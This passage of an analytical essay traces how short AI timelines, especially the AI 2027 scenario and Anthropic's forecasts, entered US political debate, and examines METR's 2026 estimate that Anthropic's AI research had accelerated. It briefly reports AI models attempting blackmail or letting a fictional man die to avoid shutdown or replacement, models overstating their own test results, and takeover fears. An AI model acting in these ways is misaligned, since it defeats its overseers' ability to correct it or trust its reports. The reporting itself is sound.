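| House members, June 2025 hearing | None said so | No | No, but a witness from Anthropic gave the date | Proposed bills, none tied to a date |
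| House members, September 2025 hearing | None said so | No | No, but one witness quoted Anthropic's date | Discussed bills, none tied to a date |

### Vance and the scenario

Vance was the next guest on Douthat's podcast, six days after Kokotajlo. In the episode, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, he described a world that might come "very soon", in which no bank account is safe from hackers and AI has crippled communications in space. He said these things worried him. He hadn't listened to Kokotajlo's interview, but he told Douthat, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on."

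Vance never named the paper, but he almost certainly meant *AI 2027*, as Pethokoukis (2025) wrote two days later in *Cold War lessons for an Age of Superintelligence*. When Kokotajlo appeared on the 80,000 Hours podcast in August 2026, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) counted Vance among the scenario's millions of readers.

Reading the scenario doesn't seem to have persuaded Vance that change will come as fast as it describes. Douthat asked how likely AI was to cause a profound economic revolution during the Trump administration, which lasts until January 2029. Vance replied that new technology usually makes workers more productive instead of replacing them, and pointed out that there are more bank tellers now than when the cash machine was invented. He agreed with Douthat that this was a slow pace compared with other people's predictions.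 He was much more worried about teenagers forming relationships with chatbots.

A person can expect AGI in 2027 and still think that employers will take years to adopt it. Vance may hold that view, but he didn't express it, so his remarks are evidence only that he had read the scenario and took some of its dangers seriously.

Douthat also asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. He said that if the United States paused and China did not, Americans might end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI. He then brought up Pope Leo XIV, whom he had spoken to that day. He thought the government was not equipped to provide moral leadership on AI and hoped the Church would.

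Vance's worry about China closely resembles the one that divides the oversight committee in *AI 2027*, but he didn't need the scenario to think of it. In February 2025, two months before its publication, he told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry (Adamson and Madhani, 2025, *JD Vance says AI is ‘on par with the invention of the steam engine’*).

Vance has since become more critical of some uses of AI. Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) contrasts his unease about people treating AI as a person with the administration's support for deregulation and data centres. His unease continues his complaint about chatbots and has no clear connection to when AGI will arrive.

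### Anthropic's date reaches Congress

On 25 June 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on AI. "2027" appears four times in the transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, said it each time. Two mentions concern electricity, because he wanted 50 gigawatts of power for AI by that year, as Anthropic had already told the White House. The other two are part of his forecast for "powerful AI".

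Nobody at the hearing named *AI 2027*, *Situational Awareness* or their authors. Three members and one witness talked about AGI, but none gave a year for it. Clark gave a year but used only his company's term. No one explicitly told the committee to expect AGI by 2027, although listeners could reasonably have taken Clark to mean that.

Clark's confidence varied during the 100-minute hearing. In his opening statement he said that powerful AI "could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027". Asked about state laws, he said that Anthropic expected "truly transformative technology" at the end of 2026. A few minutes later he spoke of very powerful systems in "single-digit years". Near the end he repeated the late 2026 or early 2027 date, without the "could". Anthropic's written statements in March had varied similarly.

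No member asked Clark how likely the date was, so the committee heard neither a probability nor a median. The odds matter more for some of the tasks he tied to the date than for others. Representative Ro Khanna asked when the government should have standard tests for dangerous abilities in AI models. Clark said ideally within a year, because powerful AI would arrive soon after that. A year is a sensible deadline even if powerful AI has only a modest chance of arriving by early 2027, since having the tests too late could be very harmful. The case for building 50 gigawatts of power by a fixed date depends more on the odds, because the money is wasted if the demand comes much later.

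The date also entered a political dispute over a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which Congress was considering. Representative Darin LaHood asked whether a patchwork of such laws would slow the country down. Clark answered that there was very little time and that the country needed a federal framework. He later told Representative Seth Moulton that, without one, Congress should keep open the option of state action. Moulton hoped this answer would inform his colleagues' votes later that week.

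This was the closest any official at the hearing came to using a short timeline as a reason to act. Congress rejected the moratorium, but probably not because of the timeline. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, published the same week, describes a fight over federal broadband money in which several Republican senators opposed the moratorium. It mentions no senator worried about AGI arriving in 2027.

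### What members worried about

Members had other reasons to worry about losing control of AI. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, played a clip that he said came from *The Matrix* and warned of a rogue AI army. He also cited a report that OpenAI's chief scientist had wanted to build a bunker before releasing AGI, and described an Anthropic experiment in which an AI chose to let a fictional man die to avoid being replaced. Representative Neal Dunn brought up another test, in which a Claude model had tried blackmail to avoid being turned off. Clark assured Dunn that companies look for such behaviour and publish what they find, but Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt a lot better.

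Krishnamoorthi said he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to obey the laws that apply to people. He gave no date for AGI and credited neither text.

Representative Nathaniel Moran came closest to the argument that Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* share. He understood that AI would soon be able to do its own research and development, and asked how the United States could use this without China gaining the same ability. Clark said nobody would want a system to design its successor if it occasionally attempts blackmail. Another witness, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, called an AI that can build its own successors "the very clear red line in which the danger starts".

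Moran may have come across the idea in either text, in a briefing, or in Anthropic's own material; the transcript doesn't show which. AI Futures Project's tabletop exercises have included congressional staff, so the scenario could also have reached members without anyone naming it in public. Its absence from a transcript therefore doesn't prove that it had no influence, but this possibility isn't evidence that it had any.

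### Three years in one hearing

Samuel Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, testified before a House Oversight subcommittee on 17 September 2025. In the House Oversight Committee's *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025), the transcript of the hearing, Hammond says Clark had recently testified that he expected transformative AI as soon as the end of 2026 or early 2027. The transcript doesn't mention 2027 anywhere else. Hammond was citing a company's forecast from less than three months earlier, which had used the term "powerful AI" rather than "transformative AI".

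Hammond did not fully adopt Clark's date. He said that even if such forecasts were on trend, AI's abilities would stay uneven for at least several more years, so it might prove new theorems and still fail at things people find trivial. The subcommittee's chairwoman, Nancy Mace, said that Elon Musk expected the "singularity" as early as 2026, and asked Hammond to define the word and give his own date. He defined it in two ways, as a point beyond which nobody can predict the future and as the time when AI can build its own successors.

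Hammond called 2026 "a pretty aggressive expectation" but thought AI would cross something like that threshold within the decade. He leaned towards 2029, the year that the inventor Ray Kurzweil had given in 1999 for the arrival of human-level AI. Mace said people in the technology business had told her it would take a thousand or two thousand days, which would mean mid-2028 or early 2031 if they were counting from the hearing.

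Minutes later, Representative John McGuire told Hammond, "you said you think singularity, based on your experience, will be 2026". Hammond had just said otherwise, but he had no chance to correct McGuire, who immediately asked another witness, Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, for her date. She thought it would take longer and still found the idea rather hypothetical. She had already told the subcommittee that she was sceptical about AGI for the foreseeable future.

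Someone could therefore leave the hearing with 2026, 2027 or 2029 in mind, depending on which exchange they remembered. Defense One's *How the rapid pace of AI connects to China’s threats toward Taiwan* reported 2029, which was Hammond's own view. McGuire mistook a date that Hammond had discussed for Hammond's forecast, and newspapers made a similar mistake about Kokotajlo a few months later. The witnesses and members were also giving dates for different milestones, so their answers would have been hard to compare even if everyone had quoted them correctly.

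Some of the evidence in *AI 2027* did come up at the hearing. Hammond cited METR's time horizons, which he said were doubling every four to seven months. GPT-5, then OpenAI's latest model, had a time horizon of two hours and 17 minutes. He expected two more doublings in eight to 14 months, which would take the time horizon past a full working day. He did not mention the scenario or the 2027 date it had reached by extending METR's trend.

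His advice didn't depend on the exact year either. He wanted the government to monitor leading AI systems, restrict exports of advanced chips, and support research on understanding and controlling AI, all of which could be worth doing whether human-level AI was two years away or four.

### The call for a Manhattan Project

Aschenbrenner's essays more plausibly anticipated official policy, because he had predicted a government AGI project. According to The Free Press, he warned in June 2024 that AI was the most important national security challenge since the atomic bomb. Five months later the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI before anyone else.

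Two commissioners, Michael Kuiken and Randall Schriver, later explained the proposal to Axios. Kuiken said he had put the idea to his colleagues himself. He argued that they should expect China to surprise them at any time and not wait for the intelligence agencies to discover that China was ahead. Neither commissioner mentioned Aschenbrenner, *Situational Awareness* or a year for AGI.

The interview therefore does not establish a link between the proposal and the essays. The order of events allows for one, but the Manhattan Project is an obvious comparison for anyone who thinks of AI as a strategic weapon, and Kuiken also compared the plan to the Apollo programme. He described the plan as a set of contracts with AI companies, and the commission left the details to the executive branch.

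The Manhattan Project comparison came up again at the June 2025 hearing. Representative Ritchie Torres wanted the United States to pursue AI with the same urgency, because he thought the first country to reach superintelligence would probably be the superpower of the century. Clark replied that the analogy was partly wrong, since private companies had created the most advanced AI and were still building it. Torres didn't say when he expected superintelligence.

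Even when a publication uses the same year as the forecasts, that is weak evidence that they influenced it. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published by Marine Corps University Press, includes a fictional Chinese announcement about AGI in 2027. The year could have come from Aschenbrenner or from *AI 2027*, but anyone writing a story about the near future has to choose a year, and 2027 is an unremarkable choice.

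### Does a near date encourage a race?

Some critics think that both texts have made the future they describe more likely. The notes to The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China #3* list *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* as scenarios that, in one speaker's view, "hyperstition the race", or help to bring it about by predicting it. This is plausible, because officials who believe that AGI is two years away and will decide which country dominates the century have a strong motive to hurry and little time to negotiate.

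Critics of this kind saw Vance's answer to Douthat as confirmation. Vance had read a long warning about a race that ends in human extinction, but when Douthat asked him about a pause, he immediately thought of China winning. These critics think a writer who presents the choice as pausing or beating China has already lost the argument, because American politicians will always choose to beat China.

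Defenders of the scenario draw the opposite conclusion from the same exchange. The American government had treated new technologies as contests with China for years, so Vance could have been expected to reject a pause outright, but he said he didn't know. He also accepted the question's premise that AI might get out of control, which few people would have expected from a vice president who had gone to Paris to argue against regulation.

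The defenders are right about the order of events. The United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022, before *AI 2027* or Aschenbrenner's essays existed. In *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, the host introduces Ben Buchanan, President Biden's former AI adviser, as someone at the centre of efforts to stay ahead of China. Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race* cites President Trump's order on American dominance in AI, signed soon after he returned to office in January 2025. *AI 2027* can't have caused any of these efforts. Aschenbrenner's essays could have influenced the later policies, but not the original decision to compete.

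Talk of an AI race doesn't depend on a near date or lead to one particular policy. Foreign Affairs notes that in May 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, cited the need to win the race to justify selling advanced chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. A month later, Clark cited the same need to argue for stricter limits on chip sales to China.

The government's decisions on chips also seem inconsistent with the idea that officials were racing to a 2027 deadline. Defense One reported that the White House had allowed Nvidia in July 2025 to sell its H20 chips to China, and had opposed a bill that would have given American buyers first refusal. Hammond told the House Oversight Committee that such sales could roughly double China's capacity to run advanced AI. The decisions may have had commercial or diplomatic reasons, but they would have been a strange risk for a government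 that expected AGI within two years and feared that China would get there first.

There is better evidence that a near date can make rivalry seem more dangerous. Defense One reasoned that if China's leaders expected AGI within four years, their pressure on Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, became more menacing, because they might accept a global depression in return for a lasting lead. It noted that Chinese state media increasingly favoured 2029 as the date for AGI. This is a journalist's inference, not a policy, and it concerns 2029, which suggests that the critics' argument applies to any date a few years away, not just 2027.

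### Does it encourage caution?

The June hearing also included more caution than its title, *Why U.S. AI Must Lead*, suggests. Moulton wanted an international agreement, like the Geneva Conventions, to limit the most extreme uses of AI. Representative Jill Tokuda asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their systems, and whether any country's mistake could create an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with. Beall proposed a narrow dialogue with China if uncontrollable AI seemed imminent, but also wanted the United States to compete hard for commercial and military supremacy.

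Transformer wrote that members had shown a level of "situational awareness" that would have been unthinkable a few months earlier. But *Congress Asks Better Questions*, by the AI commentator thezvi, described most of the hearing as rehearsed talk about democracy defeating authoritarianism, with some excellent questions in between. Both descriptions fit the transcript. Representative Dusty Johnson said that the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many members, and then asked whether too much attention to safety might slow the country down.

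It is much harder to show that either text produced this caution. The members who explained their fears cited experiments, a report about OpenAI and a film. In Beall's testimony, a short timeline strengthened the case for talks with China. Thomas Mahnken, a defence analyst who testified beside him, worried more that Americans would move too slowly because they were thinking about everything that might go wrong.

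Vance's interview with Douthat is the clearest, though limited, case of influence. Kokotajlo's warning gave Douthat a subject to raise, and Vance had already read the scenario. *AI 2027* helped bring the idea of a pause into a public conversation with the vice president, but nothing Vance said suggests that the conversation or the 2027 date changed what the government did.

Later policy has not included a pause. According to The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to June 3, 2026* (2026), a White House order that month told agencies to build a classified test of AI's hacking abilities. It also invited companies to share some leading models with the government for up to 30 days before release, and ruled out mandatory licensing. The order came a little under a year after Clark asked for tests within a year and Beall asked for a classified testing programme. It closely resembles their requests but may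 not have resulted from them, since many people had been asking for government tests and AI's hacking abilities had become a more urgent problem in the meantime.

Diplomacy has progressed even less. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two "barely controlled" races, one among a few companies and one between the United States and China, and sees little sign of an arms control agreement.

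Vance questioned whether China would join a pause. A later date for AGI would allow more time to find out, but it wouldn't settle the question. Pethokoukis opposed a pre-emptive pause, but he concluded from the scenario that the US and Chinese governments should start talking at once about how each would behave if AGI were close. He thought that point might be two years away, ten, or much further off. *AI 2040*, a later scenario from the AI Futures Project, addresses Vance's doubt more directly, since in it the two countries make a deal that each can verify.

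## What evidence brought the authors back to 2027 in November 2026?

The AI Futures Project returned to 2027 mainly because of an outside assessment of Anthropic. On 5 November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was causing most of the speed-up. In the group's update five days later, all six authors expected a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027. In August, even Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates, had given SAR only an even chance of arriving before 2029. The assessment covers only one company, though, and the public can't see most of the evidence behind it.

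### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal figures on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. It took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

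Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report discloses that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow the company down. METR conceded that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

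The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, gained about 15 points a year on it before October 2025 and have gained about 29 a year since.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main benchmark analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
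| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

A figure of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. METR gave two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic may have trailed its rivals in 2025, so that some of its later gains were catching up, in which case 1.4 is closer to the truth. Or the rivals may have tuned their earlier models more heavily to these benchmarks, which would have inflated their old scores and made 1.4 too low.

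Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could see a single step up with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. Adding the newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made that interpretation harder to defend.

METR was less certain about the cause of the acceleration than about its measurement. It attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty, and thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers reported "signs of life". The speed-up so far has come mostly from AI helping people rather than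 replacing them, as a SAR would.

METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next twelve months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the project. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low. It also thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

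### Why doubling the pace takes so much help

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why twice the progress requires much more than twice the help from AI. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not read the unredacted version.

*AI 2027* assumed that better algorithms supply half of all AI progress. Under that assumption, if only algorithms speed up, they have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. Cotra put the required speedup at 2.5 to 3 times, then widened the range to 2 to 3 because METR's numbers were uncertain.

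Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In the simplest economic model of this, with the two inputs equally important,

speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(research labour × experimental compute).

If experimental compute stays on trend, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping the new pace takes more help every month. Cotra roughly estimated that AI must now be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast at everything they do, including thinking and talking to each other.

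This is close to what the staff reported in informal Slack polls, which they answered with emoji reactions. The average speed-up in their answers had reached about 12 times by October. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

### How the group got to 1.7

Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI itself had sped up progress to 1.7 times the historical pace. They combined METR's figure for the overall speedup, a doubling, with its guess that AI caused 80% of it. If the causes multiply together, AI contributes a factor of 2^0.8, or 1.74, and everything else contributes the remaining 1.15.

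Both inputs could easily be different. Using the 1.4 figure for all developers and keeping AI's share at 80% gives an AI-caused speed-up of only 1.31. Using the full doubling but attributing half of it to AI gives 1.41.

The group calculated that an overall pace of 1.7 times normal put events five months ahead of *AI 2027*, which would match them with the scenario's spring of 2027. A cruder comparison gives a smaller lead. If algorithms supply half of all progress, they must improve 2.4 times as fast as normal to produce that overall pace. The scenario has them improving 3 times as fast by January 2027, so this comparison puts reality at most two months ahead. By either estimate, events had moved faster than the 75% pace the group had been reporting in the summer.

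The speed-up also came sooner than the forecasters had thought likely. Kokotajlo's August model, the most aggressive of the group's, had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November below 4%. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15x to 1.3x during 2026. Mowshowitz gave the surprise less weight because Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5x six weeks before METR's report.

### Six routes to a date

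The update dates SAR in several ways. Five are simple extrapolations and the sixth uses the AI Futures Model.

| Method | Main assumption | Date for SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's judgement about research keeps improving at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | The speed-up that staff report keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | AI keeps taking over research tasks at Anthropic as it has recently | Late 2027 |
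| Uplift per index point | Each new point on the capabilities index speeds up software research by more than the last | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Software improvements feed on themselves until superintelligence, in about a year | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Only simulations that match the 1.7 count | February 2027 |

Research taste is the most interesting of the simple methods because it doesn't require progress to accelerate further. If progress continues at its recent, faster rate, AI's taste reaches the required level in July 2027, or in September after accounting for uncertainty in the inputs. Someone who doubts that AI progress will feed on itself could therefore still get a date in 2027.

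The automation method rests on Anthropic's own records, which the website Globaia describes. The company divided the work of making its models into 378 kinds of task and rated how much of each Claude did. Claude led 1% of the work in March 2026 and 26% in August, where leading means doing most of a task and having a person approve the result. It had not fully automated any of the work. Claude also helped produce the ratings, which exactly matched staff ratings 59% of the time, while two staff members matched each other only 35% of the time. Six monthly figures are a limited basis for a projection to the end of 2027, especially since the last tasks may be the hardest to hand over.

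The two dates for uplift per index point depend on when AI began to help. If the staff's reports are accurate, the date is December 2027. If AI was contributing almost nothing a year earlier, growth since then has been steeper and the date is July.

For the last method, the group left its model unchanged and kept only the simulations that showed a speed-up of about 1.7 in November 2026. Their median SAR date was February 2027. In these runs, AI typically had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the median date moved later because the remaining runs accelerated less steeply.

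Filtering assumes the 1.7 is correct. Suppose, with invented numbers, that METR would report a figure like this 80% of the time if AI's contribution were that large, and 10% of the time if it were much smaller. Someone who began with the 4% from Kokotajlo's August model should then put the chance of the large contribution at 25%. The group concluded instead that the model had been wrong, which is reasonable after such a miss. But it couldn't determine why, and it called its attempts to find out highly preliminary. The February date therefore comes from a model that its makers thought needed repair.

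The methods also share much of their evidence. Several draw on Anthropic's benchmarks, its task ratings or its employees' impressions, so their agreement on 2027 is weaker support for that year than six independent measurements would be.

### What the authors forecast

The six authors forecast that SAR would likely arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

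The range for TED-AI runs from well below even odds to well above, so the group is more confident about automated AI research in 2027 than about AGI, as it defines the term, that year. The change is still large, because in August Kokotajlo had given TED-AI a 23% chance by the end of 2027, which is below the bottom of the new range.

How much progress 2027 brings depends on whether the recent jump repeats. Globaia reports that if the current pace holds, the year will bring about two years' worth of progress at the old rate. If each gain speeds up the next, its model gives four to five years' worth. The newsletter Scheme argued that a one-time jump fits the data equally well, and that if one bigger training run caused it and the true speed-up is 1.2 to 1.5, superintelligence would come around 2030. METR is confident that training compute was not responsible, which counts against that cause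 but doesn't rule out a one-time gain from a better method.

### Chips or researchers?

Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings in an explainer, then changed his mind. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) doubts that AI caused as much as 80% of the acceleration. METR had ruled out faster growth in the compute for training models but was less definite about the compute for experiments. A company whose researchers suddenly became more productive would want to give them more chips, so Anthropic had probably done so.

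Tadepalli used a model of Greenblatt's to estimate that if experimental compute were at twice its trend level, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no change in AI's help. The same point weakens Cotra's calculation, in which doubling experimental compute halves the labour speed-up needed, from 4 to 9 times down to 2 to 4.5 times.

Tadepalli also thought the reported labour speed-ups were too high to believe. He calculated that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers or 91% of its experimental compute than give up its best models. When OpenAI asked its own staff a similar question, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's compute, or 40% of its people, to use the latest models instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculated that this implied a labour speed-up of about 1.3 times and overall progress only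 10% to 12% faster.

That survey is an imperfect test, because it asked about another company and compared new models with GPT-5.2, which was already helping. Other evidence falls between the extremes. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He inferred that, if the code was as good as before, coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Colleagues at METR disagreed. In METR's (2026) survey on AI use, the median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, and METR saw reasons to suspect that even those answers were too high.

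Greenblatt had doubted a fourfold productivity figure from Anthropic earlier in the year. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* distinguishes getting more out of some tasks from working four times as fast at everything, including meetings. He thought a fourfold speedup at everything was very unlikely, but wrote that he would radically shorten his timelines if he came to believe it.

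Tadepalli's estimates still imply that progress sped up, but by less. Multiplying 1.24 for experimental compute by 1.11 for AI's help gives a speedup of about 1.38, close to the 1.4 that METR found across all developers. Tadepalli expected AI's contribution to be somewhat higher than the survey implied. If he is roughly right, AI is speeding up progress by a factor of much less than 1.7, and a company can't keep doubling its experimental compute relative to trend.

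He also pointed to Google DeepMind, which had caught up with its rivals in public models even though its published results on automating research looked more like OpenAI's than Anthropic's. If help from AI decided which company led, the company with the most help should have been pulling ahead. He admitted that DeepMind might still be behind on internal models, where Anthropic's acceleration shows most clearly.

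### Can AI choose what to try?

A SAR has to come up with good ideas as well as carry them out, and results on direct tests of coming up with ideas look worse than the benchmark trends. In October, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* described a test in which two models had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better but still fell short, even though they had already been exposed to the method.

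METR found a similar weakness two weeks after its Anthropic assessment. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), including one to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, while their performance on coding continued to improve exponentially.

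These results are compatible with METR's doubling, since AI can greatly speed up research by writing code and running experiments that people have chosen. They are harder to reconcile with the filtered model, in which AI typically had the taste of a median researcher by September. Epoch AI's test covered one invention and did not include Anthropic's strongest internal models, so it can't show that AI will still fail at this in late 2027. But it suggests that the group's extrapolations depend on the ability with the least evidence.

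Tadepalli's other main objection is about the step after SAR. AI that automates AI research might still need data from other fields, such as medicine or law, before it could match experts in them. People who expect AGI much later usually dispute this step, and METR's report covers only AI research. The AI Futures Model treats the move from SAR to TED-AI as more of the same kind of progress, so confidence in the TED-AI forecast depends on an assumption that the new evidence didn't test.

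Mowshowitz largely accepted METR's conclusions and had already moved to early dates, though he allowed that the estimates might be wrong or bottlenecks might appear. He reportedly still put the chance of SAR arriving in 2027 below 50%. The researcher Ege Erdil expected much later dates than the group. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Dwarkesh Patel published in late November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

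Others moved the opposite way. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, had come to think AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and had called for a pause.

### A second company's data

On 22 November OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, which bears on whether the acceleration is limited to Anthropic. Pretraining loss measures how badly a newly trained base model predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that this loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to model size and training data, would have suggested a slowdown.

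The AI Futures Project had already published its update, so this evidence didn't influence it. The evidence does come from a different company and a different measurement, so a quirk of Anthropic's benchmarks is a less likely explanation. But the sevenfold figure is not comparable with METR's doubling, because a given fall in loss doesn't translate into a fixed gain in ability. The curve also doesn't show whether AI or people found the improvements behind it.

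### How the new date travelled

News organisations led with the speed-up. The Associated Press story, published by Scripps News as *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), opened by reporting that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. The story came out five days before the forecast, so could not have included it. By 20 November, Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, had described METR's study as heavily redacted and reported that it had sparked fears of AI improving itself without limit.

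Bloggers repeated the year, which the AI Futures Project had made easy by titling its post "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", without a probability. Tadepalli correctly quoted the 35–65% range for TED-AI but then shortened it to "they predict superintelligence in 2027". The group ranks superintelligence above TED-AI, and even TED-AI has less than an even chance in the lower half of the range. Globaia's page included both milestones, the range and the condition about slowdowns, all in a few sentences.

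### What a slowdown would change

Alongside that condition, the authors called it incredibly urgent to pause or substantially slow frontier development, ideally through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They thought companies were not on track to align a SAR and that China could probably steal the method for training one.

On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Its smaller-scale research would continue. The AI Futures Project modelled the delay in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

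Two or three days is about 6% of six weeks. The effect is probably so small because the delay holds up one large training run while researchers keep improving the methods it will use. A delay like this is therefore well short of the "substantial" slowdown under which the forecast would no longer apply.

A real pause could matter far more. If the chance of TED-AI before 2028 is 50% without a serious slowdown, near the middle of the group's range, and 10% with one, then a 50% chance of such a slowdown would bring the overall probability down to 30%.
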